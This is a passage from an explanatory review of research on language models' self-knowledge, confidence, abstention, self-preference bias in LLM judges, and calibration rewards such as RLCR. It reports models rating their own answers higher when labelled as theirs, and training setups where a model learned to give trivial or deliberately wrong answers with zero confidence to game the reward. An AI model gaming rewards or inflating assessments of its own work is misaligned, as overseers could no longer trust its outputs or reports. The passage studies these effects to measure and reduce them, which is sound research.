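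Those two percentages are weak evidence by themselves. Llama answered about 78% of MMLU correctly, so a predictor that always predicted success would score just as well. Other results in the same paper are more persuasive. The predictor trained on eight models' replies had an AUROC of 0.867 for Qwen3 8B's answers, compared with 0.835 for Qwen3 8B trained only on its own replies. The joint predictor had about eight times as much training data, which may explain its lead, but data about other models evidently helped. It also worked on models that weren't in its training data, with an ECE of 0.017 for Phi-3-mini and 0.029 for Qwen3 32B. Moving to a new model harmed calibration less than moving to a new dataset.

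### Questions on which models disagree

A comparison over a whole test set can hide a model's self-knowledge. If two models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions, a predictor that works well for one will also work well for the other. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of similar-sized models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

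Researchers trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Over the full test sets, probes on the target's own activations had no reliable advantage. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions of this kind, probes on the target's own activations did better. In a version of this test with four target models and three factual datasets, they had the higher AUROC in 11 of 12 combinations.

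The advantage was small, at most 0.034 when averaged over the model's layers. The paper's figure of about 5% is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC, not five points of AUROC. The choice of questions also enlarges the advantage. Where the models disagree, any sign in the other model's activations that the other model will succeed points to the wrong prediction for the target. The gap therefore includes harm to the outside probe as well as the target's own information. But this harm could arise only if the other model's activations carried information specific to that model.

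In mathematics, the target's own activations had no advantage even on these questions. This may be because the difficulty of a calculation can be judged from the problem itself, while whether a model recalls an obscure birth date depends on what it learned in training. Consistent with this, the advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, where, according to earlier research, models retrieve facts.

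The probe in *No Answer Needed* carried over to new factual datasets better than predictors built on a separate embedding of the question's text. Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe uses information about the model's own abilities. But Ashuach and colleagues found that, on full test sets, predictors built on another language model's activations usually did as well as those built on the model's own. Comparing the probe with predictors of that kind would have been a harder test.

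A model's confidence does reflect how difficult a problem is for other models. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty of competition mathematics problems by the share of other models that failed them. They compared this with signs of uncertainty in one model, such as how often its answer changed when they reworded or reformatted the problem. The rank correlations between these changes and difficulty were 0.53 and 0.56 on two sets of problems. Even among problems the model had solved, its answers tended to change more often on those that more of the other models failed, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.55.

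A model's reported confidence seems to help a little in predicting whether its answer is right, even after accounting for the question's difficulty. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asked 12 models to report their confidence and controlled for difficulty using ratings from outside the model. Confidence explained only about an additional one percent of the variation.

Evidence about whether models can predict their own behaviour is more divided. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that a model's predictions about itself forecast its behaviour no better than other models' predictions about themselves did, and *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no advantage for self-reports about grammar and word use. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behaviour more than explanations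 from other models, even stronger ones. These findings don't directly concern correctness, for which the best current evidence suggests that models have a little self-knowledge about facts and none about mathematics.

### Does confidence affect what a model does?

Researchers can extract a confidence estimate from a model even if the model never uses it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence influences a model's decision to *abstain*, or decline to answer. Their four-phase Google DeepMind study uses SimpleQA questions with four answer options added.

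In the first phase, GPT-4o had to choose one of four options, and the researchers recorded the probability of its choice. They flattened these probabilities with a temperature of 4.1, fitted on separate SimpleQA questions. In the second phase, they gave GPT-4o the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. In the prompt, they falsely warned it that some questions might have no correct answer and told it to be cautious.

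GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence in the first phase best predicted which ones. Confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty, the relevance of documents found by a search, or the question's topic and wording. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Difficulty was measured by how often GPT-4o itself got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled, so the result doesn't separate self-knowledge from general difficulty. It does suggest that abstaining depends on how sure the model is rather than on how often it is right.

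GPT-4o's decisions about which questions to answer were a poor way to avoid errors. Its accuracy rose from 63.7% on all questions to only 69.1% on those it chose to answer. If its choices otherwise stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined.

The third phase tested whether confidence causally affects abstention in Gemma 3 27B. It used *activation steering*, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it runs. The researchers computed the pattern as the difference between the average activations on 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence questions, all answered correctly. The abstention rate was 28.2% without steering. It fell to 7.0% when they added the pattern in the high-confidence direction and rose to 66.5% when they added it in the opposite direction.

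Steering clearly controls abstention, but it is less clear that it works through confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of *abstaining*, so the pattern may just encode an inclination to abstain. They also attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving between the answers and the abstain option. This is nearly true by definition, because Gemma always picked the most probable option and so abstained exactly when abstaining was the most probable. A pattern taken from the first phase, where abstaining wasn't possible, would have been a cleaner test.

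In the last phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase affected the decision about as strongly as the instruction did. But it didn't apply the threshold literally. The fitted rule for the threshold at which it abstained half the time, leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, was roughly

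$$T_{50} = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6 ,$$

with both quantities in percent. At a confidence of 80%, this gives a threshold of 46%, so GPT-4o declined half of such questions although its confidence was well above the limit. A user who sets a threshold this way would get far more abstentions than the number suggests. The confidence in the formula is also the researchers' flattened version, which GPT-4o never saw.

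DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma models also abstained more when their confidence was lower, but how often they abstained varied widely, from 27% to 82% in the second phase. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained only 4% of the time. They had to try 20 rewordings of the prompt before Gemma followed the threshold instructions.

Stated confidence, which the researchers collected in a separate request, also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after they controlled for the confidence based on probabilities. Stated confidence was nevertheless the worse of the two at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Gemma, a probe could recover both kinds of confidence from the activations just before the answer. The same activations predicted correctness only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.59, and this information about correctness did not help predict abstention once the two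 confidences were known. Gemma's decisions to abstain apparently depended on its confidence, even when that confidence was wrong.

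## Do models favour an answer because it is their own?

When a user asks an assistant whether its last reply was right, the conversation shows that the reply was the assistant's own. Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) prompt does not mark the answer as the model's own. If that marking raises a model's confidence, the model will overrate its answers in ordinary chats even if it judges them well in a neutral prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this effect *ownership bias*.

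A similar problem can arise when a model judges its own answer against another model's. Developers use such judgments to rank models and to train new ones. A model has a *self-preference bias* if it rates its own outputs higher than their quality warrants.

### The same answer in two different turns

To test for ownership bias, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six post-trained models the same answers in two formats. In one, the user asks an MMLU question, the assistant's turn contains an answer, and the user then asks about confidence in it. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the answer. The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn instead of letting the models choose, so the test measures the effect of attributing an answer to a model, not the effect of the model having produced it.

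All six models were more confident on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn, whichever method the researchers used:

| How the researchers obtained confidence | Extra confidence in the assistant's turn | ECE, assistant's turn | ECE, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Stated percentage | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Stated phrase | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The effect varied widely. With phrases, the extra confidence was 0.46 for Qwen3 30B but only 0.03 for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2 also showed extra confidence, of 0.08 with P(True), 0.11 with percentages and 0.22 with phrases. On GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options, the six open models' averages were between 0.08 and 0.20.

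The formats differed in wording as well as in the position of the answer. For percentages and phrases, the first format uses "your answer" and the second uses "the answer". The word "your" also attributes the answer to the model, so the results still concern attribution, but they don't show how much of the effect comes only from the turn in which the answer appears.

Models may show "ownership bias" mostly because they discount the user's answers, although the term suggests that they overrate their own. When the same post-trained models judged the options without a chat template, their average ECE was 0.27 for P(True), 0.55 for percentages and 0.45 for phrases. Placing the options in the assistant's turn raised these figures by only 0.02 to 0.06, while placing them in the user's turn lowered them by 0.08 to 0.21. This comparison is only suggestive, because removing the template changes more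 than the attribution.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose that a model is more confident in an answer in its own turn because the answer's presence there suggests that the model preferred it. That inference would be sensible in an ordinary chat, but it was misleading here because the researchers had put options in the assistant's turn that the model would never have chosen. The effect was largest for some wrong answers, which got a confidence near 0 in the user's turn and up to 0.6 in the assistant's. It may therefore be smaller in ordinary use, where the assistant's turn contains only the answer the model preferred.

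They also contrast the effect with *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user, which should have made the user's answers look better to the model. This is a weak test of sycophancy because the prompt presents the answer as part of the question, without indicating that the user believes it.

Their remedy is to copy the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for a confidence. This needs no training, and when confidence was expressed in phrases, it brought the average ECE below that of the base models (0.24 versus 0.34). But the resulting confidences were still poor. Average Brier scores were 0.21 for P(True), 0.35 for percentages and 0.18 for phrases, compared with 0.19 for giving every option a confidence of 0.25. The confidences in the four options still added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on the method.

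Lower confidence doesn't always mean better calibration. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered Qwen3 4B's average P(True) by 0.16 but left its ECE at 0.21, so some of its confidences must have gone from too high to too low.

### Recognition or familiarity?

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "self-enhancement bias" for the idea that LLM judges favour their own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to that paper.

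In 2024, two groups offered different explanations for why models favour their own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries of news articles, the more strongly it preferred them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri instead attributed the preference to familiarity, arguing that judges favour text with low *perplexity*, meaning text whose tokens the judge finds probable. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model because it sampled those tokens itself.

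Hiding a text's authorship should remove the bias if recognition is the cause. If familiarity is the cause, a judge will also favour another model's answer that is just as predictable. The judge's verdict would then partly reflect the token probabilities that researchers use to measure confidence, and would have the same weaknesses.

### Why a better model should prefer its own answers

Counting how often a model votes for its own answers isn't enough to show that it is biased towards them. If a strong model's answers are better than a weak model's on 88 of 100 questions, a perfectly fair judge will vote for the strong model 88 times, even if the judge is the strong model itself.

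Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, address this by comparing the judge's votes with those of outside judges. They describe the probability that a judge votes for its own answer as $\sigma(\delta + b)$, where $\delta$ is how much better that answer is than its competitor, $b$ is the judge's bias and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The *DBG score* (for the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" judge) subtracts what an unbiased judge would do:

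$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\bigr].$$

If $\delta = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the judge chooses its own answer 82% of the time and an unbiased judge would choose it 73% of the time, so the DBG score is 9 percentage points. With the same bias and $\delta = 4$, the score is less than 1 point, because an unbiased judge would already choose that answer 98% of the time. A low score can therefore mean that the judge is fair, or only that an unbiased judge would nearly always choose its answers too.

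Chen's team combined the verdicts of three outside judges, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Most of their tests used AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended requests, such as for advice or a piece of writing. In one comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B slightly underrated itself, giving itself a win rate of 52.3% when the outside judges gave it 54.5%. Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' own ratings would have wrongly suggested that Qwen slightly favoured itself.

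The outside judges are better at estimating win rates than at identifying the better answer to a particular request. In a check on 100 requests, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a win rate of 66% over the 8B version, close to the 63% that human annotators gave it. But the judges picked the same winner as the annotators on only 74 of the 100 requests.

Larger models seemed to be fairer judges. When Qwen2.5 models judged their own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, the DBG score was 41.7 points for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion. Chen and colleagues recommend larger models as judges for this reason.

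However, a judge can get a high DBG score without favouring its own answers. Suppose a tiny model's answers are better in only 8% of comparisons, and the model can't tell which answer is better. If it votes at random, it will choose its own answer half the time, and its DBG score will be 42 points.

Random voting could also distort the comparison of base and post-trained models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a DBG score of 25.6 points, and the post-trained version had a score of 0.2. If the base version could not tell good answers from bad ones, this difference does not show that self-preference comes from pretraining.

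### Comparing equally wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate self-preference from poor judging. They define bias as the rate at which a judge votes for itself minus the rate at which its answers truly win. If its answers win a share $w$ of comparisons, and it votes for itself at a rate $v$ when its answer is better and $u$ when its answer is worse, then

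$$\text{bias} = \underbrace{w v + (1 - w) u}_{\text{votes for itself}} - w = (1 - w)\,u - w\,(1 - v).$$

Suppose a judge model's own answer is better in 60% of comparisons and worse in the other 40%. The model picks its own answer in 90% of the cases where it is better and 40% of those where it is worse. It therefore picks its own answer in $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.70$ of all comparisons, so its bias is $0.70 - 0.60 = 0.10$. This is the difference between the 0.16 of comparisons where it wrongly picks its own answer and the 0.06 where it wrongly rejects it.

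These two kinds of error can cancel out. With rates of 80% and 30%, the same judge would vote for itself 60% of the time and have no overall bias, although it would choose its own answer in 30% of the cases where that answer was worse. Roytburg's team therefore focused on the undeserved votes, $u$.

Even an undeserved vote may not reflect self-preference. The judge got the question wrong, so it may also struggle to recognise a better answer. To control for this, the researchers kept the question and the competing answer but replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also wrong or inferior. If the judge in the example votes for the replacement 38% of the time, only 2 of the 40 percentage points can be due to the answer being its own.

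They applied this control to reruns of four earlier studies, with nine datasets and 16 judges. For Chen's study, they used the answers and outside verdicts that Chen's team had released. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 models on requests where Llama 3.1 70B gave the better answer:

| Judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for other models' worse answers | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
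| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model's votes look like coin flips, which explains its huge DBG score. The larger models are much better judges, but they accept their own worse answers more often than those of other models. The control therefore reverses Chen's conclusion about size, at least for this family. (Roytburg and colleagues cite Chen's study as having found more self-preference in larger models, when it reported the opposite.)

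The pattern was similar on MMLU, where an answer key determines which answers are wrong. The difference rose from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5 3B to 19.3 for the 72B version. Among the Llama models, it rose from −12.6 points for Llama 3.2 3B to 23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B.

### How much of the bias was real?

Roytburg and colleagues report results for 54 combinations of judge and dataset. In 28 of them, judges still voted for their own wrong answers significantly more often than for other models' wrong answers. Chance alone would produce about three such results. In 21 others, the difference was zero or negative.

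The researchers' most prominent figure is 89.6%, but they describe it in two ways. In the abstract, it seems to be the share of all self-preference found in the results that remained significant. In the introduction, it is the average share of measured self-preference that comes from the judges' uncertainty. The tables support the introduction. For the 50 results that don't involve news summaries, subtracting the control reduces the undeserved votes by an average of 89.6%. Including the four news results raises the average to 93.5%.

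The average reduction still makes the remaining bias look smaller than it often was. A reduction can exceed 100% if a judge prefers other models' wrong answers to its own, as Llama 3.2 3B did on MMLU (167%). In the average, such cases offset those where a substantial bias remained. The average also gives each result equal weight, whether it covers 20 wrong answers or more than 2,000. In the 28 results that stayed significant, the average reduction was about 75%.

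The evidence also doesn't quite support calling the rest "uncertainty". The control shows that a judge would have voted for other wrong answers too, but not whether the judge was unsure or confidently mistaken.

The remaining bias might have little to do with authorship. A judge that mistakes Sydney for the capital of Australia will write "Sydney" and later vote for it over "Canberra". If the control answer is "Melbourne", the judge has no reason to vote for it. The difference will look like self-preference, although the judge would have accepted "Sydney" from anyone.

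The researchers checked for this by using only control answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's answer. Averaged over mathematics, programming and MMLU, the difference fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5 72B, but hardly changed for Qwen2.5 32B (11.6 to 11.8) and rose for Llama 3.3 70B (4.4 to 13.5). The conclusions alone therefore can't explain the whole difference. The judges may have recognised their own writing, or they may have judged their own reasoning to be sound because they would reason the same way again.

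The original evidence for self-recognition came from the news summaries. On these, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries 47% to 50% of the time, and for other models' inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points more often. This is no evidence of self-preference, but it doesn't rule it out. The other models' summaries used as controls for GPT-4 came from newer models such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and they may have been better than GPT-4's even though they lost to the same competitors.

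### Choosing between equally good answers

Another approach is to compare two answers of about equal quality, so that a fair judge should favour neither. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 requests from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers to the same request counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Human experts classified 79.8% of a set of deliberately difficult pairs the same way.

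Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline, the rate at which it chose a designated answer both times when neither was its own.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 0.226 |
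| Grok 4 Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | 0.035 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 0.395 | 0.371 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. Some of these bias scores mean little because the judge couldn't recognise good answers. On pairs with a clear difference in quality, DeepSeek-R1 chose the better answer only 55% of the time and Kimi K2 Thinking 51%. Of the 13 models that got at least 80% of these pairs right, six had a bias above 0.08, four had a bias below −0.08, and three were in between.

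The formula Yang and colleagues use for the baseline can't remove the effect of general preferences for a style, although they say it does. Each pair of outside answers enters the baseline twice, with each answer in turn as the designated one, and at most one of the two can win. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. LongCat's baseline of 0.434 means it was consistent on about 87% of pairs.

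Subtracting this corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers, but not for style. If LongCat writes in a way that most judges like, it will often choose its own answers without any special preference for itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may likewise have disliked something in its answers that it would also have disliked in another model's. To separate the effect of style from self-preference, other models would have to judge the same pairs. If they chose LongCat's answers as often as LongCat did, its choices would not show self-preference.

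### What happens when a judge is told whose work it sees?

Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison by having models choose story elements instead of writing stories, so a judge had no prose to recognise. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 of 200 ready-made elements, such as an event or a character, and did this 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Each model's choices were still distinctive, and a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a set 50.7% of the time.

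When the judges weren't told which model had made each set, seven of the ten rated their own sets higher on average than the others. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets 1.09 points more, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. They then found a self-preference of 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

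Although the average effect was near zero, some judges may have favoured their own sets while others marked theirs down, as in Yang's study. A further analysis of all ten judges allowed the effect to differ between them. The average was again not significant, but the effect varied widely, with a standard deviation across judges of 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the quality being rated.

For the second experiment, the researchers paired sets that a judge had rated about equally, one its own and one another model's. They showed each set with a label that called it either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. These are the average ratings:

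| Who made the set | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label on an answer changed its rating by about 0.43 points, while the true author changed it by only about 0.02. All ten judges gave higher ratings when an answer was labelled as their own. Compared with their ratings of unlabelled answers, six judges rated answers higher when they were labelled as their own and lower when they were labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

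The decreases may instead have occurred because the judge learned from the label "another language model" that a machine made the set. To isolate this effect, the researchers could have added a label such as "a language model", without specifying which one. They did avoid naming particular models, because a model's reputation could affect the scores. They cite a 2025 study by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them.

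In a follow-up with research proposals, the label's effect depended on the criterion. On a ten-point scale, proposals labelled as the judge's own scored 0.24 points higher for novelty and 0.20 higher overall, but 0.12 lower for feasibility.

These results agree with the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found using chat turns and confidence instead of labels and ratings. In both studies, the models responded to information about authorship that was often false. Chae and colleagues also consider their results evidence against the familiarity explanation, because the judges didn't favour their own characteristic choices when there were no labels. That evidence is weaker, since a model's own sentences may be familiar to it even if a list of story elements written by someone else is not.

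### Reducing the bias

The simplest precaution is to hide who wrote an answer. This is difficult in systems where a model revises its own earlier draft, because the conversation marks the draft as the model's own. Copying the draft into a new user message removes that mark. Chae and colleagues caution that it is still unclear whether hiding authorship works reliably in every setting. Hiding authorship also wouldn't help if the model makes the same mistake when judging as it did when answering. A different model can judge the answer instead, but a closely related one may make the same mistakes.

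Chen and colleagues tried to disguise the answers by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both in the same style. With an "attractive" style, the DBG score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Part of this drop may have come from changes in the answers' quality rather than from the disguise. If DeepSeek-V3 improved the weaker answers, the true win rate moved closer to 50%, and even a judge that votes at random would get a lower DBG score.

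They also trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same set of conversations. When these two models judged each other's answers and their own, their DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their developers had post-trained separately. Shared training probably makes two models' answers more alike, so a judge has less basis for preferring its own. Retraining models this way isn't practical for someone who wants to compare finished models.

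Asking a judge to reason before it votes has given mixed results. On mathematics, Roytburg and colleagues measured the difference between votes for a judge's own wrong answers and votes for other models' wrong answers. Reasoning raised this difference from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen2.5 7B but lowered it from 12.4 to 8.3 for the 32B version. These changes are uncertain because the figures without reasoning come from fewer than 30 wrong answers per model. On MMLU, after the control is subtracted, self-preference fell with reasoning for all five models they tested, including from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B. They write that it rose, but that is true only of the uncorrected votes.

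Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and choose the one that won on most of the five. The idea is that an appealing style is less likely to decide a specific question, such as which answer is more accurate. In four models with a strong self-preference, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, and the judges still recognised clearly better answers about as well as before. Most of the gain came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, while the average reduction for the other three was below 20%.

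## Can models be trained to judge their own answers better?

Training can change how a model judges answers, whereas hiding an answer's author only changes the information it is given. The effect of training depends on what is rewarded, and the most common reward gives a model no credit for recognising that its answer is doubtful.

### Why the usual scoring encourages guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a school exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 times, so it scores about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore gives a higher average score whenever there is any chance of being right. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3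 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, a model that admits uncertainty ranks below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. They conclude that adding more tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. Their argument is based on incentives, and they don't test whether different benchmarks would lead to different models.

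The standard way to train reasoning models, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), also uses the same scoring. A program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

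$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t} ,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 0.9 a penalty of 9. With $t = 0.75$, an answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.2 points on average, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6. A threshold of 0 gives the usual scoring.

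The question has to state the threshold because the right amount of caution depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Otherwise, a cautious model will do better on some tests and a less cautious one on others. With the threshold stated, one model can be the best at every threshold by answering exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$, which Kalai and colleagues call *behavioural calibration*. A tester can check for this by comparing right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence. Current models may need further training to do this, since GPT-4o followed such thresholds only loosely in the abstention experiments described earlier.

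### A reward for honest confidence

A model's response to one threshold reveals only whether its confidence is above or below that value. A stated number is more informative, but the reward has to make honesty the best policy, as proper scoring rules such as the Brier score do. Let $q$ be the stated confidence and $c$ the outcome, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability $p$, its expected squared error is

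$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p) .$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so stating $p$ is best.

A model trained on this loss alone can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, because $p(1-p)$ is also 0 when $p$ is 0. When Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on squared error alone in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

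Their own method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), subtracts the squared error from the usual reward for a right answer:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2 .$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$. Taking the average over both outcomes gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2 .$$

When the model's stated confidence equals $p$, the second term is zero and the expected reward is $p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the model does best by choosing its most likely answer. If Paris has a 0.6 probability of being correct and Rome 0.4, the expected reward with honest confidence is 0.36 for Paris and 0.16 for Rome. Claiming certainty about Paris would lower its expected reward to 0.20.

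Not every proper scoring rule works here. The log loss, which pretraining uses, is also proper, but subtracting it from the reward for a right answer gives an honest model an expected reward of

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) .$$

| Chance that the answer is right | Usual reward | RLCR, honest confidence | Log loss, honest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
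| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a model earns 1 for a right answer, minus the log loss on its stated confidence, an answer that is sure to be wrong earns 0, while one with an even chance of being right earns about −0.19 on average. The model therefore does better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best available answer is less than about 65% likely to be right. A larger reward for right answers would reduce this problem but not remove it, because log loss has no upper limit. Squared error never exceeds 1, so a reward of 1 for a right answer is enough to outweigh it.

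Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also answer "−1", which was always wrong. With log loss, it learned to answer "−1" with zero confidence almost every time. With squared error, it kept making real predictions, 34.4% of which were right, and its ECE was 0.02. On ordinary questions, however, log loss did not cause this collapse and performed only slightly worse than squared error.

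The mathematics also doesn't guarantee that RLCR trains accuracy as efficiently as the usual reward. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.1 to the usual reward but only 0.03 to RLCR's. RLCR therefore gives a model a weaker incentive to improve on questions it usually gets wrong.

### What RLVR and RLCR did to one model

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence.

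They trained one copy with RLVR and another with RLCR. The RLCR copy wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The RLVR copy had no training in stating confidence, so they asked it for a score after it answered. They tested both on HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present and on six other datasets, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

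| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE | Other datasets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

In this experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning (RLVR) improved calibration on HotpotQA, lowering the ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, but hurt it on the other datasets. Damani and colleagues mention only the harm in their abstract.

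The base model was already very overconfident, with an average stated confidence of about 0.93 on HotpotQA and on the other datasets. After RLVR it was almost certain of every answer, so its ECE equalled its error rate, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other datasets. The ECE fell on HotpotQA because the model got many more questions right. On the other datasets its accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence made calibration worse.

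The base model's poor results are consistent with those in earlier sections. Base models were well calibrated there when confidence was measured by token probabilities or agreement between samples, but they did poorly when they stated their confidence as a percentage.

After RLVR, the model's token probabilities still contained some information about which answers were right. On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, but the average token probability of the same answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 of RLCR's stated confidence. However, the token probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36.

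RLVR harmed calibration less in two other models that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA. On datasets other than HotpotQA, OLMo-2 7B's ECE was 0.48 before and after RLVR, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 0.28 to 0.29. The usual reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it doesn't train a model to correct existing overconfidence.

### Why the improvement shrank on other questions

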